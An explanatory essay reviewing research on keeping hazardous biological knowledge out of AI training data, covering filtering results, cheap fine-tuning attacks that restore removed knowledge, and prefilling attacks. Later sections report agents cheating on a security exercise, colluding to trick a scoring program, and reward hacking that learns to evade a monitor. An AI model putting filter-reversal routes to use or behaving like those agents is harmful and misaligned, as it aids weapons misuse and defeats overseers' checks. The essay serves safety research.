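Developing a weapon takes many steps, while reversing a fact takes only one, and models are much worse at combining facts they learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on separate facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a certain city. The models recalled the individual facts well but did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They did much better when they could write out the steps.

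The models could also combine two invented facts without writing anything down if both had appeared in the same training document. This matters for synthetic corpora such as SYNTH, whose exercises deliberately combine related passages. Such documents probably make a model better at connecting facts about harmless subjects, but could also help it connect facts that together imply something harmful.

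In the same experiments, models could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining, so their failure to combine two invented facts may partly reflect how fine-tuning stores knowledge. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) found evidence that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions immediately, but only once if it writes out its reasoning. A model without much spare capacity would therefore struggle to combine many facts without writing out its reasoning.

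More capable models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gave models questions about real facts and required an immediate answer. A typical question was who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%, although every model was close to chance at four steps. The higher scores depended partly on adding meaningless filler after the question, such as counting to 300, which seems to let a model do more computation before answering.

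MedSafetyWorld also has a two-step version, in which compounds cause intermediate changes in the body and pairs of those changes cause outcomes. The corpus states each link in both directions, and the worked answers spell out the intermediate changes. When pretraining included no reflections, the model named the right compounds in 64.2% of prefilling attacks that used the more effective of two opening words. A model can therefore reach a harmful answer through a chain of safe statements, at least when it has seen every link and practised joining such links.

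Even a model that reasons in writing has to get every step right. If it infers each step of a ten-step procedure correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right only 11% of the time. Someone who can test individual steps could correct the errors, but that takes expertise and equipment. Real weapons work also depends on practical skills that a model may not be able to infer from text. MedSafetyWorld shows that removing harmful statements can leave the harmful knowledge in place, but its success rates are very weak evidence of how well a model could infer knowledge about biological weapons. Inference is probably easier in its simple setting than in the real world, though larger models may be better at it than the tiny ones it tested.

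### What the surrounding data teaches

Researchers can use chess to measure how much of a withheld skill a model learns from the rest of its training data. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must deal with the attack immediately, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models with up to 163 million parameters on records of human games, excluding every game that contained a check.

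The models had still learned a good deal about how to respond to check. At the first check, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all the games. Some of this could come from a general ability to rank good moves highly. Marosi and Antal therefore compared pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where one move was legal in the first position and the other in the second. The smallest model ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained on all the games.

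But these models had not fully learned the rule. In a related experiment, a model was given games with checks but was not trained to predict the replies. It assigned 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

Marosi and Antal calculate how much the rest of the data contributes from the odds that each model gives to a legal reply, that is, the probability of a legal move divided by the probability of one that leaves the king under attack:

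odds without the skill's training / odds with it = τ / (1 + τ)

They call τ the corpus support. If it is zero, the other data teaches nothing about the skill. τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.014 later, so the odds from the model not trained on the skill fell from about 13% of the normal model's odds to about 1.4%. That model fell further behind as both models improved in general. This is good news for a developer who withholds data, because general progress does not automatically close the gap. But chess has fixed rules and a narrow subject, so the size of the effect in biology could be very different.

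They also withheld training on related positions, in which the king is not in check but a careless move would expose it. This reduced corpus support by 63%. Removing random positions reduced it by only 19% or 33%, roughly in proportion to the number removed. Excluding closely related material is therefore an efficient way to reduce what a model can infer, but more than a third of the support remained.

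### How wide to draw the exclusion

A developer has to choose how much related material to leave out. Some exclusions have almost no downside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that no developer benefits from having bioweapon protocols in its training data, and that developers could share filters for such content. But if a developer removes only the protocols, the corpus still contains all the ordinary science they depend on.

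Excluding more virology from the training data makes a model less useful to legitimate users. Leaving out explicit instructions for causing harm affects almost none of them. Leaving out detailed research methods as well would make the model less useful to scientists. Leaving out everything about how viruses spread and cause disease would remove many more of the facts from which a model could infer dangerous knowledge, but the model could no longer help a doctor explain an infection or a health department plan for an outbreak. Medical information about side effects poses the same problem, since a list of dangerous drug combinations protects patients but could also help a poisoner.

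The cost depends on who uses the model. Suppose a model answers a fraction a of all questions correctly, and a fraction w of its users' questions fall inside the exclusion. If it can answer none of those and is equally good at the rest, its accuracy falls from a to:

(1 − w) × a

If one question in a thousand is about virology, a general assistant's accuracy would fall from 80% to 79.9%. For a virology laboratory, w is close to 1, and the same model is nearly useless. An average benchmark score can therefore make a wide exclusion look harmless when almost all the harm falls on a small group of users. The formula also leaves out any harm to neighbouring subjects, which experiments on filtered text can measure by testing models on ordinary biology.

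Generating the corpus gives a developer finer control than deleting web pages does. The corpus could cover recognising symptoms, preventing infection and treating patients, and leave out laboratory methods. But some of the facts a doctor needs also help in working out how to cause harm. Excluding the subject more broadly seems most reasonable for an open-weight model meant for general use, because the developer can't withdraw it and few of its users need advanced virology. Specialists could use a closed model that keeps the subject, with the company checking their identity.

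## How well removing data works, and how cheaply it is undone

Nearly all the evidence on whether leaving subjects out of training data makes a model safer comes from filtering ordinary text, because nobody has published a test of a synthetic corpus designed to keep hazardous knowledge out. Filtering works fairly well, in that models learn much less about the missing subject and keep most of their other abilities. But in several experiments, restoring the missing knowledge cost less than $100 in computing.

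### How a filter finds the text to remove

O'Brien and colleagues built their four-step filter from the papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. Of these, 24,453 were on the biology topics that WMDP's questions cover and 66,360 were on general biology.

1. Llama 3.3 70B reads 15,231 of the hazard-related papers and lists scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. Llama checks each term again for relevance, and a program drops terms that are also common in the general biology papers. This leaves 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly".
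3. A text search looks for these terms in about 410 million web documents. It approves every document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
4. A classifier, a small model called ModernBERT, scores the remaining documents in chunks and rejects any document with a chunk above a set threshold.

The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most were scientific papers, so Llama also rewrote some as lectures, exams and news articles to help the classifier recognise the same content elsewhere on the web.

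The keyword list removes far too much by itself. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the hazard-related documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless used the list alone in their "strong" filter, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a short final stage on higher-quality text. Their "weak" filter also used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96% of the documents.

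Even the most compute-intensive version, which used the classifier in both stages, added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. About two-thirds of that came from running Llama to prepare the keyword list and the training examples. A developer would need to do this only once, so the percentage should be smaller for a larger model.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The table gives the models' scores on general benchmarks and on the two stricter versions of WMDP biology, where guessing would get 25%.

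| Filter | WMDP, strict multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong (keyword list only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier added in the final stage) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier added in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they lost only 40 to 50% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, so they either kept some relevant knowledge or found clues in the answer options. When the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 100,000 other multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

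The general scores barely changed. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one reading test, LAMBADA, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. None of these models was very capable. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on the ordinary version of WMDP biology, which is far below what large open-weight models score.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced a model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its margin above chance. At that filter setting, they found no significant drop in performance on science, code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge. The result is encouraging but small, because the unfiltered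 model scored only slightly above chance. They did not test whether fine-tuning could reverse the effect, which they left to future work.

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested six classification methods on examples that Claude had generated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the forbidden content, did best, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. A small fine-tuned model did nearly as well. When the researchers combined the two in a two-step filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the generated examples. A fully synthetic corpus would reduce this problem, because the developer could test a classifier on text from the same pipeline that produces the training data.

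### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document about farming, even if only one paragraph is about an infectious disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens related to the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep.

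The researchers labeled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. A language model described what each feature responds to, and 600 of them concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The researchers then used the labels to train a small classifier that could process the whole corpus with little compute.

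Rathi and Radford filtered the medical tokens in two ways. Masking lets the model read these tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, while removal replaces them with a placeholder. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams after filtering, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology.

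The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute, a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. In this setup, compute grows with the square of model size, so one 7,000th of the compute corresponds to a model with about 20 million parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line.

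The figure also measures how little the model knows, not how hard it is to teach. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the same models on medical papers. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the one trained with token removal needed only 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

Filtering seems to leave larger models further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Rathi and Radford found that this gap grew with model size, and later experiments showed the same in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. This eases the worry that larger models will infer whatever a filter removes, at least at these sizes. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that get through the filter.

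They also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at other tasks.

### Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it

A model that lacks hazardous knowledge may still need to refuse dangerous requests, if only to avoid making up answers. Some earlier research suggests that removing bad examples from the training data makes refusal harder. For instance, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this effect applies to general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge, but not to technical facts.

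Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. A model therefore doesn't need medical knowledge to learn to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford think it only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't.

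As this explanation implies, the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar to them. A developer may therefore find it hard to train a model that knows no virology to refuse questions about weapons but help with questions about vaccines.

Document filtering gave much worse results. The resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, possibly because scattered medical text had made it harder to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. A synthetic corpus could have the same problem if excluded subjects often come up in passing in the generated text.

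### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the hazard-related papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens over two passes. WMDP's questions came from papers like these, so they were close to ideal training data for the benchmark. All the models improved, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model.

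They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. A little fine-tuning on the same papers completely undid the circuit breaking. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons undid it. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the Wikipedia text because they had none to recover. This is an advantage for an open-weight model, since many users will fine-tune it for ordinary reasons.

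O'Brien and colleagues call their models "tamper-resistant" but not "tamper-robust". They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but they hope it will stop people who have little data.

### Teaching false facts instead

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make relearning harder by teaching a filtered model false information. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the hazard-related papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the content radically and kept referring to high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the data for the final stage of pretraining.

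The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but otherwise they tended to raise the model's scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it use clues in the questions. They also note that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors probably didn't teach the model a consistent set of falsehoods.

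This counts against filling a gap in a model's knowledge with plausible nonsense, but it is weaker evidence against the altered worlds that Millidge and Cannell imagined. A developer who generates the whole corpus could start from one consistent list of false facts and leave out every document that contradicts them. That might work better, but the false documents would still teach the model the forbidden subject's vocabulary and which questions matter in it. They could also make the model wrong about legitimate science that depends on the facts they replace.

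### Filtering viruses out of biological models

Some of the clearest evidence about how much effort it takes to undo a filter comes from biological models. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model trains on text. Scientists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

Several developers already filter the training data for biological AI models. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. This made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. However, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports safeguards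 in only 1.4% of biological models that are not large language models.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, a 2025 paper, tested Evo 2's filter by fine-tuning the model. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, training on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people partly restored the abilities the filter was meant to prevent. Scale AI and its research partners also found that some of the excluded knowledge may persist in Evo 2's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. Neither result shows how much of the filter's effect can be reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with.

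Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this by training both versions themselves. They followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens (a token is roughly one amino acid). The narrowest filter removed only proteins of viruses that infect people, 0.1% of the sequences. The broadest removed all viral proteins and anything similar to them, 4.8% of the sequences.

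Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks the researchers tested on viral proteins, though the smaller models showed clear losses on only some of them.

- When predicting hidden amino acids, filtered models of every size did worse on viral proteins. On other proteins their loss changed by less than 0.01.
- When ranking mutations by their effects, the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins had an average correlation with laboratory results 0.124 lower than the unfiltered model on viruses, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Its results on other proteins were almost unchanged.
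- When predicting which distant parts of a protein touch, the same filtered model lost 2.8 percentage points of precision on viruses and gained 0.6 on other proteins.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations improved by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it.

However, the damage was very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for over three-quarters of the largest filtered model's extra loss when predicting amino acids. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation for mutations fell by only 0.018. A filter can therefore look effective on average while having almost no effect on predictions for a virus that worries biosecurity experts. This may be partly because ESM-2 models are poor at predicting viral mutations even without filtering.

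Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that most of the filters had wholly or partly removed. The table shows what it cost to match an unfiltered model of the same size, at $4 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Cost to restore prediction of viral amino acids | Cost to restore ranking of viral mutations |
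|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

No recovery used more than 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the amount in pretraining. The filter therefore offers very little protection compared with having to train a comparable model from scratch. The amino-acid recovery figures in the table are for viruses that infect bacteria and for unclassified viruses. The 650-million-parameter model recovered its performance on the most dangerous pathogens with about a third as much computation. The fine-tuned models did get slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

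Restoring the removed knowledge costs more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could eventually become a serious obstacle. If it kept rising in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring the knowledge in a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This is a very rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the cost would deter a lone amateur more than an organisation.

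An attacker might not need viral data to recover part of the lost ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained between them.

### Why a filter can be durable and cheap to undo

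Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about 10 hours on a single GPU and cost about $50. They conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. That is probably too low, because the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one at the end of those runs. But a run ten times as long would cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost.

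The two descriptions are compatible. Filtering is durable compared with other safeguards, most of which fail within a few hundred steps, but almost any attacker could easily afford to undo it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER* how large this difference can be. They filtered medical documents out of a web corpus. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With 1 billion parameters, this took 20 times as much text as after filtering alone, and general performance hardly declined. But the fine-tuning still took only 2.1 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

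The table compares these results. For the first two rows, the cost assumes the same hardware speed and price as in the protein study.

| Model and safeguard | What the attack had to restore | Tokens needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion parameters, filtered | Prediction of medical papers | 100,000 | under 1 cent |
| The same, with suppression during pretraining | Prediction of medical papers | 2.1 million | about 4 cents |
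| Protein model, 3 billion parameters, filtered | Prediction of viral proteins | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters, filtered | WMDP biology scores | more than 305 million | more than about $50 |

The huge difference between the first and last rows probably comes mostly from what the researchers measured. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while answering a WMDP question usually requires a particular fact. Glarou and Jaggi's measure therefore makes relearning look easier than it would be for someone who needs technical details.

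If computation is this cheap, protection has to come from the attacker's lack of data or skill. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main bottleneck. They estimate that a good collection for fine-tuning might cost tens of thousands of dollars, based on what WMDP's datasets and questions cost. But an attacker doesn't need exam questions, and the hazard-related papers in WMDP came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. An attacker could also run a filter over a public web corpus and keep the documents it rejects. O'Brien and colleagues' whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost about $11,500 at the same hourly price, and an attacker could spend less by searching a much smaller corpus.

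Withholding data is a much stronger barrier when the knowledge is secret or unpublished, but an ordinary web-trained model would not have learned that knowledge either, so filtering adds little in that case. Filtering helps most with knowledge that is public but scattered, especially if an attacker doesn't know enough to recognise the useful documents.

The skill needed to undo data removal is harder to estimate. GovAI notes that fine-tuning a model like Evo 2 has historically taken time and skill, and Maiwald and colleagues accept that some attackers can't yet fine-tune a language model. Coding agents lower this barrier because they can do much of the programming. They help less with judging whether a fine-tuned model's answers about a pathogen are correct, which still takes expertise or a laboratory.

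### What the attacker gains from data they already have

Viral proteins are a counterexample to Millidge's claim that an attacker who already has the missing material gains nothing from the model. Anyone can download the sequences, but a person can't tell by reading them which mutations a virus would tolerate. A fine-tuned model can usefully predict this, so the attacker gains an ability that the data alone didn't provide.

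The results also suggest that an attacker needs only a small fraction of the missing material. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed a fifth of the corpus, or about 4 billion tokens. Medical text equal to 0.05% of that amount was enough to restore average performance, even with suppression. In the telecommunications experiment on SYNTH's models, a small collection of articles also produced most of the improvement.

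Other results are more favourable to Millidge. O'Brien and colleagues' models still hadn't learned some of the missing facts after two passes over thousands of relevant papers. The protein models needed data from a given family of viruses to predict that family well, because what they learned from other families transferred poorly. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on the most dangerous pathogens. Such restrictions could protect a model with public weights, but only for data that isn't already widely available.

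### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer may want a model with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. With filtering, each version needs its own training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose GRAM, a method for getting both from a single run. GRAM adds a small block of parameters to each layer for every sensitive subject. During training, virology text passes through both the main network and the virology blocks. It always updates the blocks but updates the main network only some of the time, so the knowledge tends to collect in the blocks. The developer can then delete the virology blocks before releasing the model.

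Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with 800 million parameters, making virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp removable. GRAM removed each subject about as well as filtering did and kept the others, and it needed one training run where filtering needed five. They then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from the deleted subjects to try to restore the deleted knowledge. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did, while the same attack reversed most of the effect of unlearning a subject after training. This is a weak test of durability because a determined attacker would use far more text.

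They also tried training the main network without the sensitive subjects and adding a LoRA adapter for each one afterwards. This worked about as well as GRAM for one subject at a time, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were on. GRAM's blocks didn't have this problem.

GRAM's advantage was clearest when half of the training data had no subject labels. Roland and colleagues compared each model's loss on a removed subject with the loss of an ordinary model at different points in training. The filtered model matched the ordinary model at 85% of the way through training, so it had learned most of what the filter was supposed to prevent. The GRAM model matched it at 60%. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, and the main network learned from it. With GRAM, blocks that had already specialised in a subject seem to have absorbed much of the unlabelled text about it.

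Like distilling an unlearned teacher into a new student, GRAM is meant to be as durable as filtering at a lower cost. Its main weakness is that, unlike filtering, it leaves the developer with a complete model that could be stolen. Each subject's blocks in the 800-million-parameter model contain only 49 million parameters, and anyone who stole them could restore the subject without training.

### What synthetic data would add to filtering

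Synthetic data could greatly reduce the number of hazardous documents that a developer misses. If 1% of the 410 million web documents were hazard-related, a filter that caught 98% of them would still miss about 80,000. A seed collection the size of SYNTH's is small enough for a team to check every article, so many fewer hazardous seeds should get through. The teacher model would leak some hazardous material of its own, which would offset part of this gain, but the developer can reduce these leaks by choosing the teacher carefully.

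Generated documents also come with labels, because the pipeline records the request that produced each one. Filtering lacked accurate labels in the half-labelled experiment, and GRAM could use them too. Roland and colleagues tested this on a small scale with 26-million-parameter models trained only on children's stories that a language model had generated. Each story belonged to one of 48 topics. Leaving out a topic worked similarly to filtering web text, but the effect was limited. On one missing topic, the model did as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because stories on different topics share most of their language.

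There is little reason to expect synthetic data to keep a model ignorant for longer than filtering would. If a perfect filter removes a fact from the training data, the model is in the same position as one whose developer never generated that fact. An attacker can teach the fact to either model with further training, at a cost that depends on the model's general ability, the data and the amount of training.

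A developer could use the greater control to exclude more of the surrounding science, so that an attacker would have to supply more. In the protein study, however, removing 42 times as many sequences from the 650-million-parameter model's training data made its extra loss on viruses only 1.6 times as large. Wider filters helped more in larger models.

Suppression during pretraining made relearning harder than filtering alone did, but it requires text about the forbidden subject to train against. A developer who chose synthetic data to avoid handling such text would still have to collect or generate some.

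## Which dangers a model's ignorance can prevent in use

A user can supply hazardous knowledge that a model lacks by pasting a paper into the prompt, or by connecting the model to a search engine and letting it read and reason for hours. Neither requires retraining. How much protection the model's ignorance still gives depends on whether the danger comes from particular facts or from the ability to use them.

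### Answering questions with the source supplied

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 hazard-related papers and asked it for questions that experts could answer from memory, other people would find hard, and anyone who had read the abstract would find trivial. The models got only the question in the closed-book version and also got the abstract in the open-book version.

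Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. Circuit breaking, which had failed against fine-tuning, made models much worse at using the abstracts, so adding it to a filtered model helps where filtering alone does not. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences held, including the combination. The combination therefore suits a closed model better than an open-weight one. It could also hinder legitimate users, such as a doctor who pastes in a paper about an outbreak.

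This was an easy test of reading. The researchers had already found the right abstract, and Claude had designed each question to be trivial given that abstract. The result shows that filtering did not stop the models from understanding a paragraph of biology, but it is little evidence of whether they could find the right papers, follow a long methods section or notice that two papers disagree. However, these were weak models, and stronger ones would probably do better at all of those tasks.

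### What a capable reader adds to a search

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the tool directly. This is true almost by design for the questions in their test, since a non-expert with the abstract could answer them without the model.

The reply is weaker for a project that draws on many technical papers. Suppose it takes 500 papers of 6,000 words each. A novice could run all the searches, but reading the papers at 250 words a minute would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. They would understand only part of what they read and might not know what to do with it. Many copies of a model could read the papers in parallel, explain the terms and pick out the passages that matter. They could also combine facts from different papers because they would have time to write out the steps, which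 made a big difference in Balesni and colleagues' tests.

A trained biologist can already read the papers, so the model mostly saves them time. Even with search, it can't teach hands-on laboratory skills that nobody has written down.

Ignorance may still make the model worse at finding and understanding sources. A model that has never seen a field's vocabulary may not know what to search for, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. But a capable model could start with a review article and follow its references, so missing background would probably slow it down without stopping it.

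Researchers could measure this by asking novices to plan a harmless but difficult laboratory task. Some would have only a search engine, some would also have a filtered model, and others an unfiltered one. If the filtered model helped novices much more than the search engine alone, O'Brien and colleagues' reply would be wrong. If it helped nearly as much as the unfiltered model, filtering would offer little protection against anyone with a search tool.

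### A separate database for trusted users

A model's ability to use supplied documents can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would then get full answers, while an anonymous user would be served by a model that knows little virology.

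Keeping sensitive knowledge in a restricted database resembles GRAM, which stores each sensitive subject in removable parameters, but a database is easier to correct and the developer can log every use of it. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database. But an anonymous user can also give the model documents, and if the database holds mostly published papers, restricting access to it only makes those papers harder to collect.

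Even so, for a closed model, that extra work may expose an attacker. A successful jailbreak is enough with an ordinary model, because the knowledge is already in the weights, but an attacker using an ignorant model must also get the relevant documents into the prompt, by uploading them or through a search tool that the developer runs. A paper on making a virus more transmissible is probably easier for a classifier to recognise than a disguised question, and the developer can also block some search results. Neither measure works for an open-weight model, because users can connect it to any search engine and nobody monitors the prompts.

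### Dangers that depend on facts

O'Brien and colleagues write in a blog post that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses. Ignorance prevents harm best in cases like this, where the danger depends on a specific recipe that the user doesn't have and the model can't look up. It also helps when the dangerous facts are public but scattered, though less if the model can search well.

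Keeping facts out of a model can only partly prevent it from helping someone make a biological weapon. That person would need facts about particular pathogens, but would also need to design experiments and work out why they failed. A model needs the same general scientific skills to help with legitimate research, so a developer can't leave them out without losing much of the model's value. As models get better at scientific reasoning, a larger share of the danger may come from skills that a filter leaves in place.

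### Skills that grow with useful ability

Finding flaws in software depends mostly on skill. A developer can leave descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but no document describes a flaw that nobody has discovered. A model finds such a flaw by reading code closely, guessing where the programmer made a mistake and testing the guess, which is also how it fixes ordinary bugs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had done original security research while breaking into the institute's hardest simulated company network. The models' safeguards were off, and the network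 had no active defenders.

Breunig (2026) argues in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* that AI companies deliberately cultivated the abilities behind such attacks. He cites an OpenAI job advertisement that describes training agents to be persistent and proactive, to operate computers, and to work with other agents. Agents showed all of these abilities in the events of July 2026 that led to OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent got stuck on an impossible security exercise and looked for ways to cheat. It found an unsanctioned message board where over a thousand agents were collaborating to trick the program that scored them.

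Removing text about hacking from the training data would not remove a model's persistence or its ability to use a computer. A developer could also leave out all code, as PleIAs did with SYNTH because of cost. That would make the model much less dangerous in this respect, but useless to programmers.

### Deception and other behaviour

Behaviour such as deception doesn't require specialised knowledge either. A model trained on novels, history and office emails will have learned what a lie is, even if its training data included no documents about deceptive AI. If O'Brien and colleagues are right to distinguish general tendencies from technical facts, deception is one of the tendencies that filtering is poorly suited to removing.

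O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers could still lead them to produce such answers. Engels and Nanda found a similar problem with fine-tuning data at Google DeepMind, where deleting examples of an unwanted behaviour often failed to remove it from the model.

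A model can also learn to cheat without any text that describes cheating. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a flawed scoring program rewards a shortcut, the model learns to take it, which researchers call reward hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes experiments in which a monitor flags reward hacking but makes systematic errors. Discarding the flagged examples did not prevent reward hacking, and penalising them taught models to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

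Cloud's alternative, GRAFT, still trains on the flagged examples but lets them change only a small set of extra parameters, which the developer later deletes. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the cheating and kept the improvement on the intended tasks. Like GRAM, GRAFT routes unwanted learning into removable parts. Unlike filtering pretraining text, it acts at the stage of training where the behaviour arises.

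Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about pretraining. They suggest removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming or sabotage, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They think this might make a model less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to do so. The effect on capability is easier to believe, because a model might not know how to evade a particular monitor unless it had read about the method.

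### What a model knows about its own training and tests

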